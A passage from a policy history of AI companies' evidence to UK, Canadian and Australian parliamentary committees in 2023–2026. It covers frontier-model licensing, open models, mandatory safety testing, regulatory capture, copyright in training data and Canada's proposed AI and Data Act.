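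- For highly capable frontier models, developers should need a licence. They would have to test a model thoroughly before release, deal with the risks they found, protect the model from theft and share information with governments.
- For the supercomputing centres that train and run those models, operators should also need a licence, with very strong security.

Larter's position was close to what Smith had told the Senate, but Smith had endorsed a framework that gave GPT-4 as an example of a model needing a licence. Larter wanted licences only for models "beyond the capabilities of today's models", which would have exempted GPT-4 and the Microsoft products built on it.

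Sherman said he broadly agreed with Larter but questioned licensing. He said it would limit competition because large companies like Microsoft and Meta could cope with advance approval but smaller ones could not.

The strength of this objection depends on which models need a licence. The committee later cited an estimate by Epoch, a research group, that within three years a state-of-the-art model could cost between $600 million and $3 billion to develop. A company that can spend that much can afford to apply for a licence. Small firms would have more to fear if a regulator later extended the scheme to cheaper models, or if it cut off the supply of open models that they adapt.

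Larter wanted licensees to make sure that nobody could steal their models. A developer that lets anyone download a model cannot meaningfully meet that condition, so Microsoft's licence could have ended the open release of any model it covered. Sherman did not mention this condition, though it would have been the most awkward one for Meta. It gave Meta its own interest in opposing the licence, separate from what small companies would have lost.

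### The comparison with company accounts

Harding asked Sherman what advance regulation would look like without a licence. Sherman said companies could assess their own models before release and document the results. Those whose models passed a certain threshold would have further duties. Companies would not have to ask the government for permission. He said the EU was considering proposals of this kind.

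Harding then suggested a middle way, like the rules on company accounts. The government does not approve every company's annual report, but companies have a standard way to show that their figures are accurate. "Yes, that is exactly right," Sherman said. He described a system in which companies would document how they met agreed standards and a regulator could "come behind" and check.

This compromise is attractive because a regulator with few experts could concentrate on doubtful cases. But Sherman's version had no equivalent of the outside firm that must examine a large British company's accounts and can refuse to approve them. In his version, the company did the assessment itself and the regulator looked at it afterwards.

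Timing also matters more for AI models than for accounts, because a company can correct misleading accounts after publication but cannot take back a model that people have downloaded. The comparison works only if detailed standards exist. Accountants have had generations to write theirs, but Sherman himself had told Harding earlier that nobody could agree on what a frontier model was.

Harding also asked who should be liable when something goes wrong. Sherman and Larter wanted to spread responsibility along the chain from the developer to the business that builds a product, and Sherman included the user. Microsoft argued in its written evidence that developers could not address the risks of many uses they would never see. Zoë Webster of BT, which used such models, told the committee that BT might be held responsible for a model without knowing what data it was trained on or how it had been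 tested. The committee recommended that the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, review liability.

### Whether a developer can recall a model

The Bishop of Leeds asked both witnesses about open models and quoted Hogarth's remark that a closed system gives a government something closer to an off switch. Sherman replied that people should name specific risks, and that the "sci-fi-style superintelligence" some worried about was by most accounts far away. Larter said developers should be very careful about openly releasing the next generation of frontier models, which someone might use to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

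The bishop also asked whether Meta released models for the good of society or for its own benefit. Sherman said it could do both. He said that outside developers had improved Meta's first LLaMA model until it could run on a laptop, and that better tools for making content would lead people to use Meta's services more. This was a franker account of the company's motives than Yann LeCun had given the Senate Intelligence Committee in September.

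Stowell then asked whether a company could stop people using a model that turned out to be unsafe, or recall it like other products. Sherman said it depended on the technology. He talked about testing before release, Meta's guide to responsible use, filters that other companies could add and the model's licence terms. None of these measures would let a company recall a dangerous model, and someone who wanted to misuse one could ignore the guide and remove the filters.

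No company can recall a model once people have copied it. Larter might have said this, but Stowell was short of time and invited him to speak only if he had something "really exciting" to add, and he let her move on.

In its written answer, Google DeepMind told the committee that once a model is openly available, people can get round any safeguards and no one can reverse the spread of its capabilities. Google had a commercial reason to stress this danger, since it kept its most advanced models closed, but the technical point is correct.

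Stowell returned to open models at the end. She thought both companies now favoured a mixture of open and closed models, which seemed like a shift for each, but both denied having changed their minds. She also pointed out that they had talked mostly about Britain using AI and hardly at all about Britain building it, perhaps in competition with them. Sherman said there were opportunities if Britain removed barriers to development, such as copyright.

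### Google DeepMind, Aleph Alpha and the missing witness

OpenAI was due to appear at the following week's session, which the House of Lords' *Lords Committee to quiz OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Aleph Alpha* (2023) announced on Friday 17 November. Later that day OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and his return was still under negotiation when the committee met the following Tuesday. Nobody from the company was available. Stowell said she expected OpenAI to honour its commitment, and it sent written evidence in December.

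The committee therefore could not question the best-known AI company in person. Stowell had planned to ask whether OpenAI would carry out its reported threat to leave the EU because of the AI Act, which the EU was then negotiating. OpenAI acknowledged in writing that scientific measurement of the risks of frontier systems was "still nascent". This was a helpful admission from a company whose chief executive had asked the Senate for licences based on safety tests. But peers could not ask him how he reconciled that request with the limits of risk measurement.

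Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind and a Cambridge professor, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 21 November 2023 that AI was too important not to regulate and too important "not to regulate well" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He preferred rules for each sector, because the risks of a self-driving car differ from those of a medical system, and he did not ask for licences. This position matched the government's White Paper and was closer to IBM's in Washington than to Microsoft's.

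Baroness Fraser asked him whether the public could have enough confidence in companies' own pre-release tests. He replied that companies always needed to do work before and after release. He called assessments by outside bodies such as the AI Safety Institute "incredibly valuable" and hoped the institute would start quickly, but he did not say whether companies' own tests were good enough.

Lord Hall asked about transparency, and Ghahramani warned against expecting too much from it. He said that knowing the value of every one of a model's hundreds of billions of parameters would not show how the finished product would affect people. He thought regulators should look at the whole system, including its safeguards.

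Jonas Andrulis, the founder of the German company Aleph Alpha, disagreed in part. He objected to the EU's plan to regulate general-purpose models regardless of their use. A business that used a model for entertainment had little reason to worry about factual errors, he said, and companies would put creative energy into compliance when Europe was already behind the US and China. But he wanted developers to reveal more about their methods, because businesses were relying on models they could reach only through another company's servers and never inspect. Aleph Alpha published its methods and was moving towards open models, so it could meet such a rule more easily than its larger competitors.

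Fraser also asked Andrulis for credible warning signs that the next generation of models was becoming dangerous. Andrulis said this was difficult. He said models had already done things that some of the best researchers had thought impossible, and that everyone agreed they were not completely sure they had everything under control.

### How the committee dealt with the companies' interests

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* on 2 February 2024. The committee treated the argument over open and closed models as partly a competition for favourable rules, with each side "seeking a beneficial regulatory framework". It also wrote that witnesses' own interests had shaped some of their arguments. The table sets out what the companies that gave oral evidence wanted and what they stood to gain.

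| Company | Preferred approach to regulation | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Licences for future frontier models and the computing centres behind them | Large cloud business; sold access to OpenAI's models |
| Meta | Agreed standards, with companies documenting their own assessments | Gave models away and earned its money from advertising |
| Google DeepMind | Rules for each sector, with some outside testing | Google kept its most advanced models closed |
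| Aleph Alpha | Rules for uses, and more openness about methods | Smaller European rival that published its methods |
| Stability AI | Evaluation of the most powerful models; competition as a policy goal | Smaller rival that released open models |

The peers backed neither side. They wanted competition to become an explicit policy objective, almost exactly as Brooks had asked, but they left out his words "open innovation" and added that the objective did not mean favouring open models over closed ones. They thought a ban on open models would be disproportionate and probably ineffective. They asked the AI Safety Institute to find ways to track models after release and to review which kinds developers could safely publish.

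The committee called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing". Companies can capture a regulator by lobbying, but the committee said capture can also happen without bad faith, when officials who lack technical knowledge come to depend on a small group of industry experts and write rules that suit those experts' employers. It noted that industry groups representing open and closed developers were multiplying, and that technology companies were reportedly paying the salaries of congressional staff who worked on AI.

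Neil Lawrence had warned the committee of regulatory capture at its first hearing. He held the DeepMind professorship at Cambridge and had worked for Amazon, so he had close ties to the industry he was criticising. In written evidence, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also warned the peers against letting large AI companies form a "government-protected cartel". The firm invested in AI start-ups, so it had a financial interest in opposing strict rules.

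To protect the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the regulators, the committee proposed that officials:

- measure how new policies and standards affect competition
- have critics challenge proposals systematically before ministers adopt them
- get more technical training
- publish proposed standards and benchmarks for consultation.

It also wanted safeguards at the AI Safety Institute. It recommended a public statement within six months of each appointment to a senior government AI role, confirming that the appointee had dealt with their conflicts of interest. The peers emphasised that they had found no link between Hogarth's investments and government policy.

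These practical suggestions addressed the main problem with company witnesses more directly than anything the Senate subcommittee proposed in its hearings. But they depended on the government having staff who could disagree with a company on technical grounds. When the committee asked ten regulators about their expertise, Ofcom, the communications regulator, reported 60 data scientists and machine learning experts. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which would have to deal with biased systems, had no AI governance specialists or data scientists.

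The committee quoted Ghahramani's approval of the government's spending on supercomputers but identified him in that passage only as a Google DeepMind executive. He had led the review that recommended much of the spending, as he had told the peers in November.

### Mandatory tests with the power to stop a release

The committee thought it would be naive to rely on voluntary commitments from a few companies. It cited OpenAI's crisis as evidence that the executives a government makes a deal with can change overnight. It also pointed out that Britain had no testing agreements with Chinese companies, and that 25 years of lawsuits and controversy in the technology industry suggested the current goodwill would not last.

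Stowell's unanswered question about recalls led to one of the report's firmest proposals. The peers found no clear set of powers that would let the government make a company follow its safety advice or deal with a dangerous model after release. A minister, Viscount Camrose, had suggested that the developer of such a model might break some existing rule. The committee was not satisfied and called for mandatory safety tests of "high-risk high-impact models". Developers would share the results with the government, which could:

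- require a company to act on safety recommendations
- suspend a model's release
- order a recall, or order websites to take a model down.

A take-down order could stop a popular website from offering a dangerous model, but it would not affect copies already on private computers. For open models, the power to suspend a release would therefore matter much more than the power to recall one.

Unlike Larter's licence, the scheme would not have required most developers to get permission in advance. But it would have let the government test a model and then stop its release, which is much of the power a licence would give. In this respect it would have gone further than Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill.

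The committee also took up an idea similar to Harding's comparison with accounts. Regulators could not examine every model and every use themselves, so the peers wanted official standards and accredited auditing methods.

They did not define which models would need the mandatory tests, but suggested that the AI Safety Institute combine several measures, including size, computing power, cost and ability, and avoid creating barriers for open developers. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, had told them that AI had nothing close to even the first stage of a medicine's trials. Like Amodei's proposal in Washington, theirs therefore had the weakness of relying on tests that nobody had yet developed.

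The government would probably need an Act of Parliament to stop a private company from releasing a product, which was also in some tension with the committee's view that "extensive primary legislation" on language models would be premature. A short Act could have been enough, but ministers who did not want to legislate could quote the committee in their support.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

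The committee was less worried about extreme risks than Amodei, Bengio or Russell had been in Washington. It thought a catastrophe, such as an AI-assisted attack that killed more than 1,000 people, was unlikely within three years, though it could not rule one out. McLean had confirmed there were no agreed warning signs, and the committee asked the AI Safety Institute to publish some as an immediate priority.

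They called wider concerns about existential risk, meaning a threat to human life worldwide, "exaggerated". They thought it almost certain that no such risk would materialise within three years and highly likely that none would within a decade. They did not want the issue to distract ministers from more immediate dangers or from the economic benefits of AI. They thought the government had already shifted too far towards a narrow view of safety.

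The evidence they cited was less reassuring. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of the AI company Cohere, did not see a strong existential risk from language models. Russell told the peers that such models were not on the direct path to superintelligence but were "a piece of the puzzle". He said the systems of 2023 could not make and carry out long-term plans, but he could not say with any certainty that fixing this would take more than 20 years. Developers have since made AI agents much better at long tasks. Some industry surveys cited in the report estimated a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035.

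A reasonable reader could conclude from this that the risk was low, but the witnesses disagreed too much to justify the committee's level of confidence about a whole decade. The companies also had interests on both sides. A focus on extreme risks may help large developers that want strict rules for frontier models, as several of the committee's witnesses complained, while dismissing those risks helps companies that want to release models freely.

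### The government's reply

The government initially rejected the report's findings. On 6 February, four days after the report came out, the science and technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. Stowell said the government's new policy paper seemed to have a good deal in common with the committee's findings, and asked why the department had issued a statement rejecting them. Donelan replied that the two did have a lot in common.

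The paper, published that day, was the government's response to the consultation on its White Paper. Ministers accepted that every country would eventually need to legislate on AI, but only once people understood the risks better. Until then, ministers would rely on existing regulators and voluntary cooperation from developers.

Donelan sent the formal response slightly later than the usual two months. In her covering letter of 17 April, Donelan (2024) agreed with the committee that language models would bring changes comparable to the invention of the internet. The response did not lead to the mandatory tests that the peers wanted.

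In her reply of 2 May, Stowell (2024) welcomed the government's agreement with the committee on the stakes and the overall approach, but asked it to go further in several areas. According to Computer Weekly, she repeated the call for competition in AI to be an explicit policy objective. She was most critical of the government's work on copyright, which she called "inadequate and deteriorating" (quoted in the House of Lords' *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*).

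On 16 May Donelan (2024) answered by defending the government's "pro-innovation approach". Six days later Sunak called a general election, which his party lost. The Lords did not debate the report until 21 November 2024, more than nine months after it was published. Lord Vallance replied as minister for the new Labour government, which had made its own promises about AI (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024).

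### The Commons inquiry and access to unreleased models

The House of Commons science committee had started a broader inquiry into AI governance in October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Hugh Milward of Microsoft and Jen Gennai of Google gave evidence in February 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4 and the government published its White Paper. The same month, Adrian Joseph of BT told MPs that Britain should invest in its own large language model, an idea the Lords committee later asked the government to explore.

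In its interim report of August 2023, the Commons committee listed 12 challenges for AI governance, including bias, privacy, open-source models and existential risk. The committee feared that, without a new law, other countries would set the standards before Britain did. It recommended a narrow AI bill in that November's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, but ministers did not include one.

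The MPs published their final report in May 2024, just before Parliament dissolved for the election. They were worried by suggestions that the AI Safety Institute had been unable to access some companies' models before release. Politico had reported in April that several leading developers had not provided the early access that Sunak had announced. The committee asked the government to name any developers that had refused and to publish their reasons. It also said the next government should be ready to legislate if the existing approach left gaps.

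Access to unreleased models was the most useful test so far of what the companies had promised, because only they could give it to the institute and no law required them to. The Lords committee had predicted that voluntary agreements would not be enough in the long term, and MPs were hearing of problems within seven months of the Bletchley summit.

The companies became more cooperative. Later in 2024 the institute and its US counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 model before their release. These tests showed that early access was practical, which weakens any claim that a legal requirement would be unworkable. But the developers still decided which models the institute could access, when and for how long.

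### The promised AI bill

Labour won the July 2024 election with a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech that month, the new government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation for these companies, but it did not list a bill. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a law would come the following year that would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the AI Safety Institute independence from his department.

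This would have put part of the Lords committee's recommendations into law. It was also a modest demand, since the leading companies had already publicly agreed to let the government test their models.

The bill did not appear. In February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and declined to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. The Guardian reported that month that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration, which opposed strict AI rules. In June the newspaper reported that the bill would be delayed by at least another year because Kyle now wanted a larger one that would also cover copyright. A narrow bill on frontier models might have passed fairly easily, but adding copyright would bring the government into a dispute between AI companies and the creative industries.

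Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a private member's bill in November 2023 to create an AI authority that would coordinate the existing regulators. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but it lapsed when Parliament dissolved. He introduced it again in March 2025. Private members' bills rarely become law without government support.

In September 2026 another parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, urged countries on 30 November to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) that he had indicated international principles should come before a British bill.

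There is a good argument for this order. The companies that Labour promised to regulate are mostly American, and they could delay releasing models in Britain if its rules were much stricter than those elsewhere. But the Lords committee had concluded in 2024 that international coordination, which it expected to be difficult and probably slow, must not delay action at home. John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at the University of York, had warned the peers that Britain would fall "far behind the curve" if it waited for other countries to agree. As of early December 2026, no law yet entitled the AI Security Institute to test a company's model before release.

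## 2023–2026: Evidence to the UK Parliament on copyright

The Lords inquiry into large language models also covered copyright, on which the AI companies faced organised opposition. Publishers, newspapers, authors and musicians had trade associations, lawyers and the backing of a creative sector worth £108 billion. They knew copyright law and what their work sold for, though they had no more access to the inner workings of the companies' models than the peers did.

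### What UK law allows

Training a language model usually involves copying text. The developer downloads the text, cleans it, turns it into numbers and uses them to adjust the model. Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, not the facts or ideas, so learning from a book is not an infringement in itself. But copying the book generally requires the copyright owner's permission unless an exception applies.

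The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) identifies two relevant exceptions in the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. One allows someone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining (using software to find patterns in large amounts of material), but only for non-commercial research. The other allows temporary copies that are an essential part of a technical process and have no economic significance of their own. Neither clearly covers a company that trains a commercial model in Britain.

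In 2022 the Intellectual Property Office proposed allowing data mining for any purpose, which companies wanted. The government dropped the proposal after the creative industries and the Lords committee objected, and asked both sides to agree a voluntary code instead.

Whether copying is lawful also depends on where it happens. According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), large AI firms said they trained their main models abroad, usually in the United States. Developers there rely on "fair use", a defence that courts apply case by case. A company could therefore say it obeyed the law without claiming that British law permitted the copying.

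### OpenAI's written evidence

The committee asked OpenAI to explain its position on copyrighted training data and its options for building models without it. In evidence dated 5 December 2023, OpenAI (2024) replied that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". It said that copyright covers almost everything people write or draw, including blog posts, scraps of software code and government documents. It wrote that a model trained only on books and drawings from more than a century ago might be an interesting experiment but would not meet the needs of "today's citizens".

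This was true, but it did not show that developers had to use works without permission. A work is still under copyright after its owner has licensed it, so a developer can use copyrighted works and have permission for all of them. OpenAI named licensed material as one of its three main sources of data, along with public internet pages and information from its users and trainers. It did not say how good a model would be if it were trained only on licensed, openly licensed and very old material. The peers needed to know that, but their question was about avoiding copyrighted data rather than unlicensed data.

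The companies' opponents agreed that models needed the data but disagreed completely about the price. The Society of Authors told the committee that AI systems "would simply collapse" without creators' work, and concluded that developers should pay for it.

OpenAI also claimed that "copyright law does not forbid training", but did not say which country's law it meant or which exception it was relying on. Three weeks later, the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in the United States.

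### Lord Foster's questions to Meta and Microsoft

On 14 November 2023 Lord Foster, a Liberal Democrat, put the creators' case to Rob Sherman of Meta and Owen Larter of Microsoft. According to the transcript published by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, he suggested that a company clearly needs a licence if it copies text to build a commercial product. Sherman began by saying that he was not an expert in copyright, and "certainly not an expert in UK copyright".

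Sherman said that Meta trained its models on public data. Foster asked whether he was confident that none of it was under copyright, and Sherman said he was not the right person to answer. A week earlier, the head of the Publishers Association had told the committee about Books3, a collection of 120,000 pirated books. Nobody pointed out to Sherman that Meta's paper on its first LLaMA model, published that February, listed Books3 among the training data and called it publicly available.

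"Public" data could therefore include stolen copies that anyone could download. In 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic could train on books under fair use but could not build a library from pirated ones. The company then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in a settlement that the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee cited in 2026.

Foster also asked whether Meta should pay. Sherman would not discuss its legal obligations, but he was cautious about forcing AI companies into "bespoke agreements with individual rightsholders" or making them pay for content that had no economic value for them. This is in tension with his statement that models need massive datasets, but both can be true because a single book makes almost no difference to a model that depends on millions of them.

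That is a good argument against negotiating with every author separately but a weak one against paying them, because collecting societies already license large numbers of works together and share out the money. The IP Federation, an industry group, told the committee that even a licensing framework was not feasible for large-scale AI.

Foster asked Larter three times whether creators should get paid. Larter pointed to copyright exceptions in the EU and Japan, and warned that if data became too hard to obtain, only very large companies would be able to train models. The concern about competition was reasonable, but Microsoft was one of those companies and would also have saved money under such exceptions. Larter's one commitment was that Microsoft would take on the legal risk if its Copilot assistant produced something that infringed copyright. Foster welcomed this but said his question was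 about how companies built the models.

### Technical, legal and economic authority

Zoubin Ghahramani of Google DeepMind separated these subjects more carefully the following week. In the transcript from the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, he says that he is "a researcher, not an expert on copyright" before making several technical points:

- No register shows the copyright status of everything on the web, so the software that collects pages cannot check it.
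- More data generally makes a general-purpose model better, though a small, high-quality collection can be very useful for a specialist one.
- Developers cannot yet completely remove the influence of a particular work from a trained model.

The peers had good reason to give his answers weight, because Google's researchers had trained many models and could measure these effects. His last point also weakened the case for the policy he favoured, which was to let owners opt out of training. If a model can't unlearn a book, an author who opts out late can protect the book only from future models.

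The companies also had special authority on what they had copied, because only they had the full records. This would have been the most useful expert evidence they could give, but Sherman could not say what had been copied. When Lord Kamall asked whether developers could keep records for rightsholders to consult, Ghahramani called this technically challenging. Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha said that letting owners search for their material and demand its removal would be a massive hindrance to small firms.

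Company witnesses knew no more about the law than an independent copyright lawyer, and two of them said they knew less. Each side had only half of the knowledge relevant to payment, since a developer knows what data is worth for training its models and a publisher knows what sales it may lose. Each also had a reason to exaggerate. Legislators did not need to defer to either side on what payment would be fair.

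### The case for creators

Dan Conway, chief executive of the Publishers Association, had told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 7 November that developers infringed copyright when they collected, stored and handled books. According to the transcript, he wanted them to ask permission, disclose what they used, pay for it and credit the source. Owners of large catalogues could sell licences directly, and owners of smaller ones could join a collective scheme.

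Hayleigh Bosher, a copyright scholar at Brunel University London who said she represented neither side, also thought that this kind of copying needed a licence. She rejected the comparison between a model and a person reading, saying that a reader enjoys the story while a developer copies it to create a business. But she would not say that all AI infringed copyright, because outsiders did not know what most developers had copied or whether they had private licences.

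Richard Mollet spoke for RELX, which publishes scientific and legal information and also builds AI tools. He called the choice between innovation and copyright a "false dichotomy". RELX's interests on both sides of the debate made him a useful witness, though the company also sold licences for data mining.

The creators' evidence also had faults. Conway argued that the exception for temporary copies could not apply because the original books had economic value. He misdescribed the legal test, which is whether the temporary copy has independent economic significance, though his conclusion may still have been right. No one from a leading AI developer was on his panel to correct him, and Meta and Microsoft gave evidence on a panel without any publishers or authors.

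Sherman and Ghahramani both recommended robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs whether they may copy a website. This was one of the companies' main suggestions, and newspapers responded to it in writing. DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, said that publishers often could not tell whether a program was collecting pages for a search engine or for AI training, so if they blocked it, they might disappear from search results and lose revenue.

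### The committee's finding

In its February 2024 report, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee sided firmly with creators. The peers said it was unfair for technology firms to use other people's work commercially without permission or payment, and to make vast sums from it. They accepted that applying copyright law to language models was complex, and did not rule on whether any particular company had broken it. But they thought the purpose of copyright was clear and that the law was failing to achieve it.

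Sherman had told the committee that the courts might take "a decade or more" to settle the legal question, and the committee cited his estimate as a reason for the government to act sooner. A minister, Viscount Camrose, had declined to give the government's view of the law, and the committee asked ministers to publish that view. The committee also wanted copyright owners to have a way to check training data, and said ministers should prepare to legislate if talks on a voluntary code had not succeeded by spring 2024. The talks failed in February 2024.

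### The opt-out proposal

The new Labour government opened a consultation on 17 December 2024 with four options, and said the existing position could not continue. It preferred option 3, which resembled EU law.

| Option | Effect | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leave the law as it is | A mixture of creators, academics and technology firms |
| 1 | Require a licence in all cases | Most creators |
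| 2 | Allow data mining for any purpose | Several developers of large models |
| 3 | Allow it unless the owner opts out, with rules on transparency | Google, with changes; some other technology and research groups |

The government received about 11,500 responses. Of those who used the online form, 88% chose option 1, 3% chose option 3 and 0.5% chose option 2. Many people sent copies of template answers, so these figures reflect the creative industries' organising more than public opinion. Even so, few respondents chose option 3, which the government had put forward as a compromise.

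Some developers also opposed it. They thought that if opting out was easy, so many copyright owners would do it that the exception would be almost useless. OpenAI worried that owners might reserve their rights at any time, which would require a new legal review before every training run. In 2023 it had told the Lords that it led the industry in letting creators opt out and looked forward to offering more ways to do so. Those opt-outs were voluntary, and OpenAI could decide how and when they applied.

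### The Data (Use and Access) Act

The Data (Use and Access) Bill was going through Parliament at the same time, and Baroness Kidron, a film director and crossbench peer, proposed amendments to it. They would have reinforced copyright law as it applied to AI models and made developers reveal which works they had used. More than 400 people from the creative industries signed a letter of support. A group of AI founders, investors and academics called the amendments a serious threat to Britain's chance of leading in AI.

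The Lords repeatedly voted for versions of the amendments, and the Commons kept removing them. Chris Bryant, a minister, said that the government wanted genuine transparency but that a bill about data was the wrong place for it. According to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026), the two Houses compromised by having the government publish two documents. The Act, passed in June 2025, required an economic assessment of the four options and a report on how developers use copyrighted works, both by March 2026, but did not require developers to disclose anything.

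### The 2026 reports

The Lords committee, now chaired by Baroness Keeley, held another inquiry to inform the government's work. Google was the only leading AI developer to answer questions in person. It sent Roxanne Carter, its global lead on intellectual property in government affairs, who was better suited to the subject than the 2023 witnesses. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft sent written evidence, and Anthropic does not appear on the witness list. Three industry groups also testified, but they could not be expected to know what each company had copied.

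In its report of 6 March 2026, the committee urged the government to rule out option 3 and to require developers by law to disclose their training data. It found little evidence that weaker copyright would greatly expand Britain's AI sector. It also compared the creative sector's contribution to the economy, £124 billion in 2023, with the AI sector's, £11.8 billion in 2024. The comparison shows what Britain could lose, but not how much a change in the law would help or harm either sector. The government expected most of the benefit of AI to come from its use in other industries.

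The government published its own report on 18 March. Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026) quoted the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, as saying that the government "no longer has a preferred option". The government said it would not change copyright law until it was confident that reform would help both the economy and the public. In the meantime, it would gather evidence, leave the licensing market alone and work with industry on voluntary good practice for transparency. The law firm Osborne Clarke expected a consultation that summer on the narrower matter of AI copies of people's voices and faces.

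The delay was partly justified because the courts were still deciding important questions. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court held that a model trained abroad could in principle be an infringing copy in Britain, but only if it contained or reproduced the original work. Getty had not shown that Stability AI's model did, and an appeal was pending when the government reported.

The creative industries had stopped the copyright exception that AI companies wanted, but the companies could still train models in the United States and sell them in Britain. An author who suspected that a model had been trained on a pirated copy of a book still had no legal right to see the list of works used to train it.

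## 2024: Companies before Canadian and Australian committees

Canada already had a bill for AI companies to discuss, whereas in Washington and London they had mostly discussed rules that had not been drafted. The Canadian government had introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten federal privacy law. Company witnesses who appeared before the industry committee of Canada's House of Commons in February 2024 could therefore object to particular clauses. Later that year, an Australian Senate committee pressed Amazon, Google and Meta on how they used people's data, but it had no bill to discuss with them.

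### The Canadian bill and the companies' amendments

AIDA would have required organisations that develop or deploy "high-impact" AI systems to identify and reduce those systems' risks, according to The Logic's *Tech giants to Ottawa* (2024). The original text left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. In late 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that listed types of high-impact system and added duties for general-purpose ones, such as large language models. An AI and data commissioner reporting to the minister would have helped enforce the act. Companies that committed offences under it could have faced fines of up to 5% of their global revenue.

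Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft testified together on 7 February 2024. All four said that, as far as they knew, the government had not consulted them before introducing the bill, though they had since raised their concerns with the government. The table, based on the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 109* (2024), lists the main changes they asked for.

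| Company | "High-impact" systems | Penalties and enforcement | Responsibility and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Start with decisions that affect human rights, health or safety | Clearer criminal provisions | Separate duties for developers and deployers; more use of sector regulators |
| Google | Add a test of material harm, and factors such as severity and probability | Objected that a company could face penalties for a likely breach | More use of sector regulators |
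| Meta | Remove content moderation and ranking; add a test of material harm | Objected to the commissioner's remote access to company data | Match duties for general-purpose AI to international agreements |
| Microsoft | Narrow the definition and set duties by level of risk | Rethink the use of criminal penalties | More detail on how companies can show that they comply |

The witnesses disagreed about what the bill did. Amanda Craig of Microsoft told MPs that it would apply the same rules to an AI system that decides mortgage applications and one that plans delivery routes. Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services accepted that the bill distinguished high-impact systems from others, but thought the distinction was too vague. She asked whether a police officer's autocorrect would count as high-impact, because the list of high-impact systems covered AI used by peace officers. Foster's complaint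 was easier to fix, since a clearer definition would have resolved it. No MP asked why the two companies read the bill differently.

Meta made the most specific objection. One of Champagne's amendments classed systems that moderate or rank online content as high-impact, which would have covered the software that chooses what people see on Facebook and Instagram. Rachel Curran, Meta's head of public policy for Canada, called this content regulation "through the back door". Jean-Denis Garon, a Bloc Québécois MP, asked whether Meta also chose what people saw, and she said it did. She wanted Parliament to cover this in a separate bill on online harms. The government introduced one later that month, but it never became law.

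Curran thought the original version of AIDA was "quite good and quite workable", because it left the details to regulations that Canada could align with other countries' rules. Rick Perkins, a Conservative, disliked leaving the details to regulations because he thought Parliament was writing penalties for something it had not defined.

### Claims about foreign law

All four companies said that Canada was out of step with other countries. This argument was useful, but parts of it were weak, and MPs could have checked it without access to the companies' models. Brad Vis, another Conservative, asked whether any other AI law had a fine as large as 5% of global revenue, and none of the four witnesses knew of one. Yet two months earlier, EU negotiators had agreed on fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for banned uses of AI and up to 3% for most other breaches. The companies' argument was stronger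 on criminal penalties, which the EU's AI Act did not contain.

Curran also said that the EU act lacked the support of countries such as France. Nobody on the committee corrected her, although representatives of all 27 member states, including France, had approved the act five days before the hearing.

She said that if Canada set a stricter standard than anyone else, Meta could afford to comply, but "maybe" some products would not launch there. IT World Canada reported the remark under the headline *Meta may not bring some products to Canada unless proposed AI law*. MPs had reason to take her seriously, because Meta had already removed news from its Canadian services in response to a law that would have made it pay publishers.

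### Sceptical questions from MPs

Brian Masse, a New Democrat, listed fines the companies had paid in the United States and Europe for breaching privacy and other rules. He asked whether Canadians had suffered the same violations and received any compensation. The witnesses mostly did not know, and Foster said she represented only Amazon's cloud business. Masse saw the committee's choice as whether to trust the government's regulations or the companies.

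Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal, asked which of the companies had adopted Canada's voluntary code for generative AI. None had. Curran said that Meta had asked to join and learned that the code was only for Canadian companies. The others cited work by the G7 group of large economies or commitments they had made to the White House.

Near the end, Garon said he was confused because the witnesses agreed that AI needed regulation but found this bill inadequate and kept suggesting changes to other laws, including the Criminal Code, the Copyright Act and the Canada Elections Act. He asked whether this was "a rather clever way" of saying that they wanted no regulation. Foster denied it and said that existing laws could often deal with a problem faster. Her example of sexual deepfakes was a good one, since a short change to the Criminal Code could cover them. When Garon asked each company for a written list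 of the statutes it would change, she called this "a significant undertaking".

### What the researchers told the committee

Two days before the companies appeared, four people from universities and research institutes gave evidence. Yoshua Bengio, who had called for licences before the US Senate in July 2023, told MPs that an imperfect law was better than none. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 108* (2024), he thought superhuman AI could arrive within two decades and possibly within a few years, while AIDA would take about two years to become enforceable. He proposed three changes:

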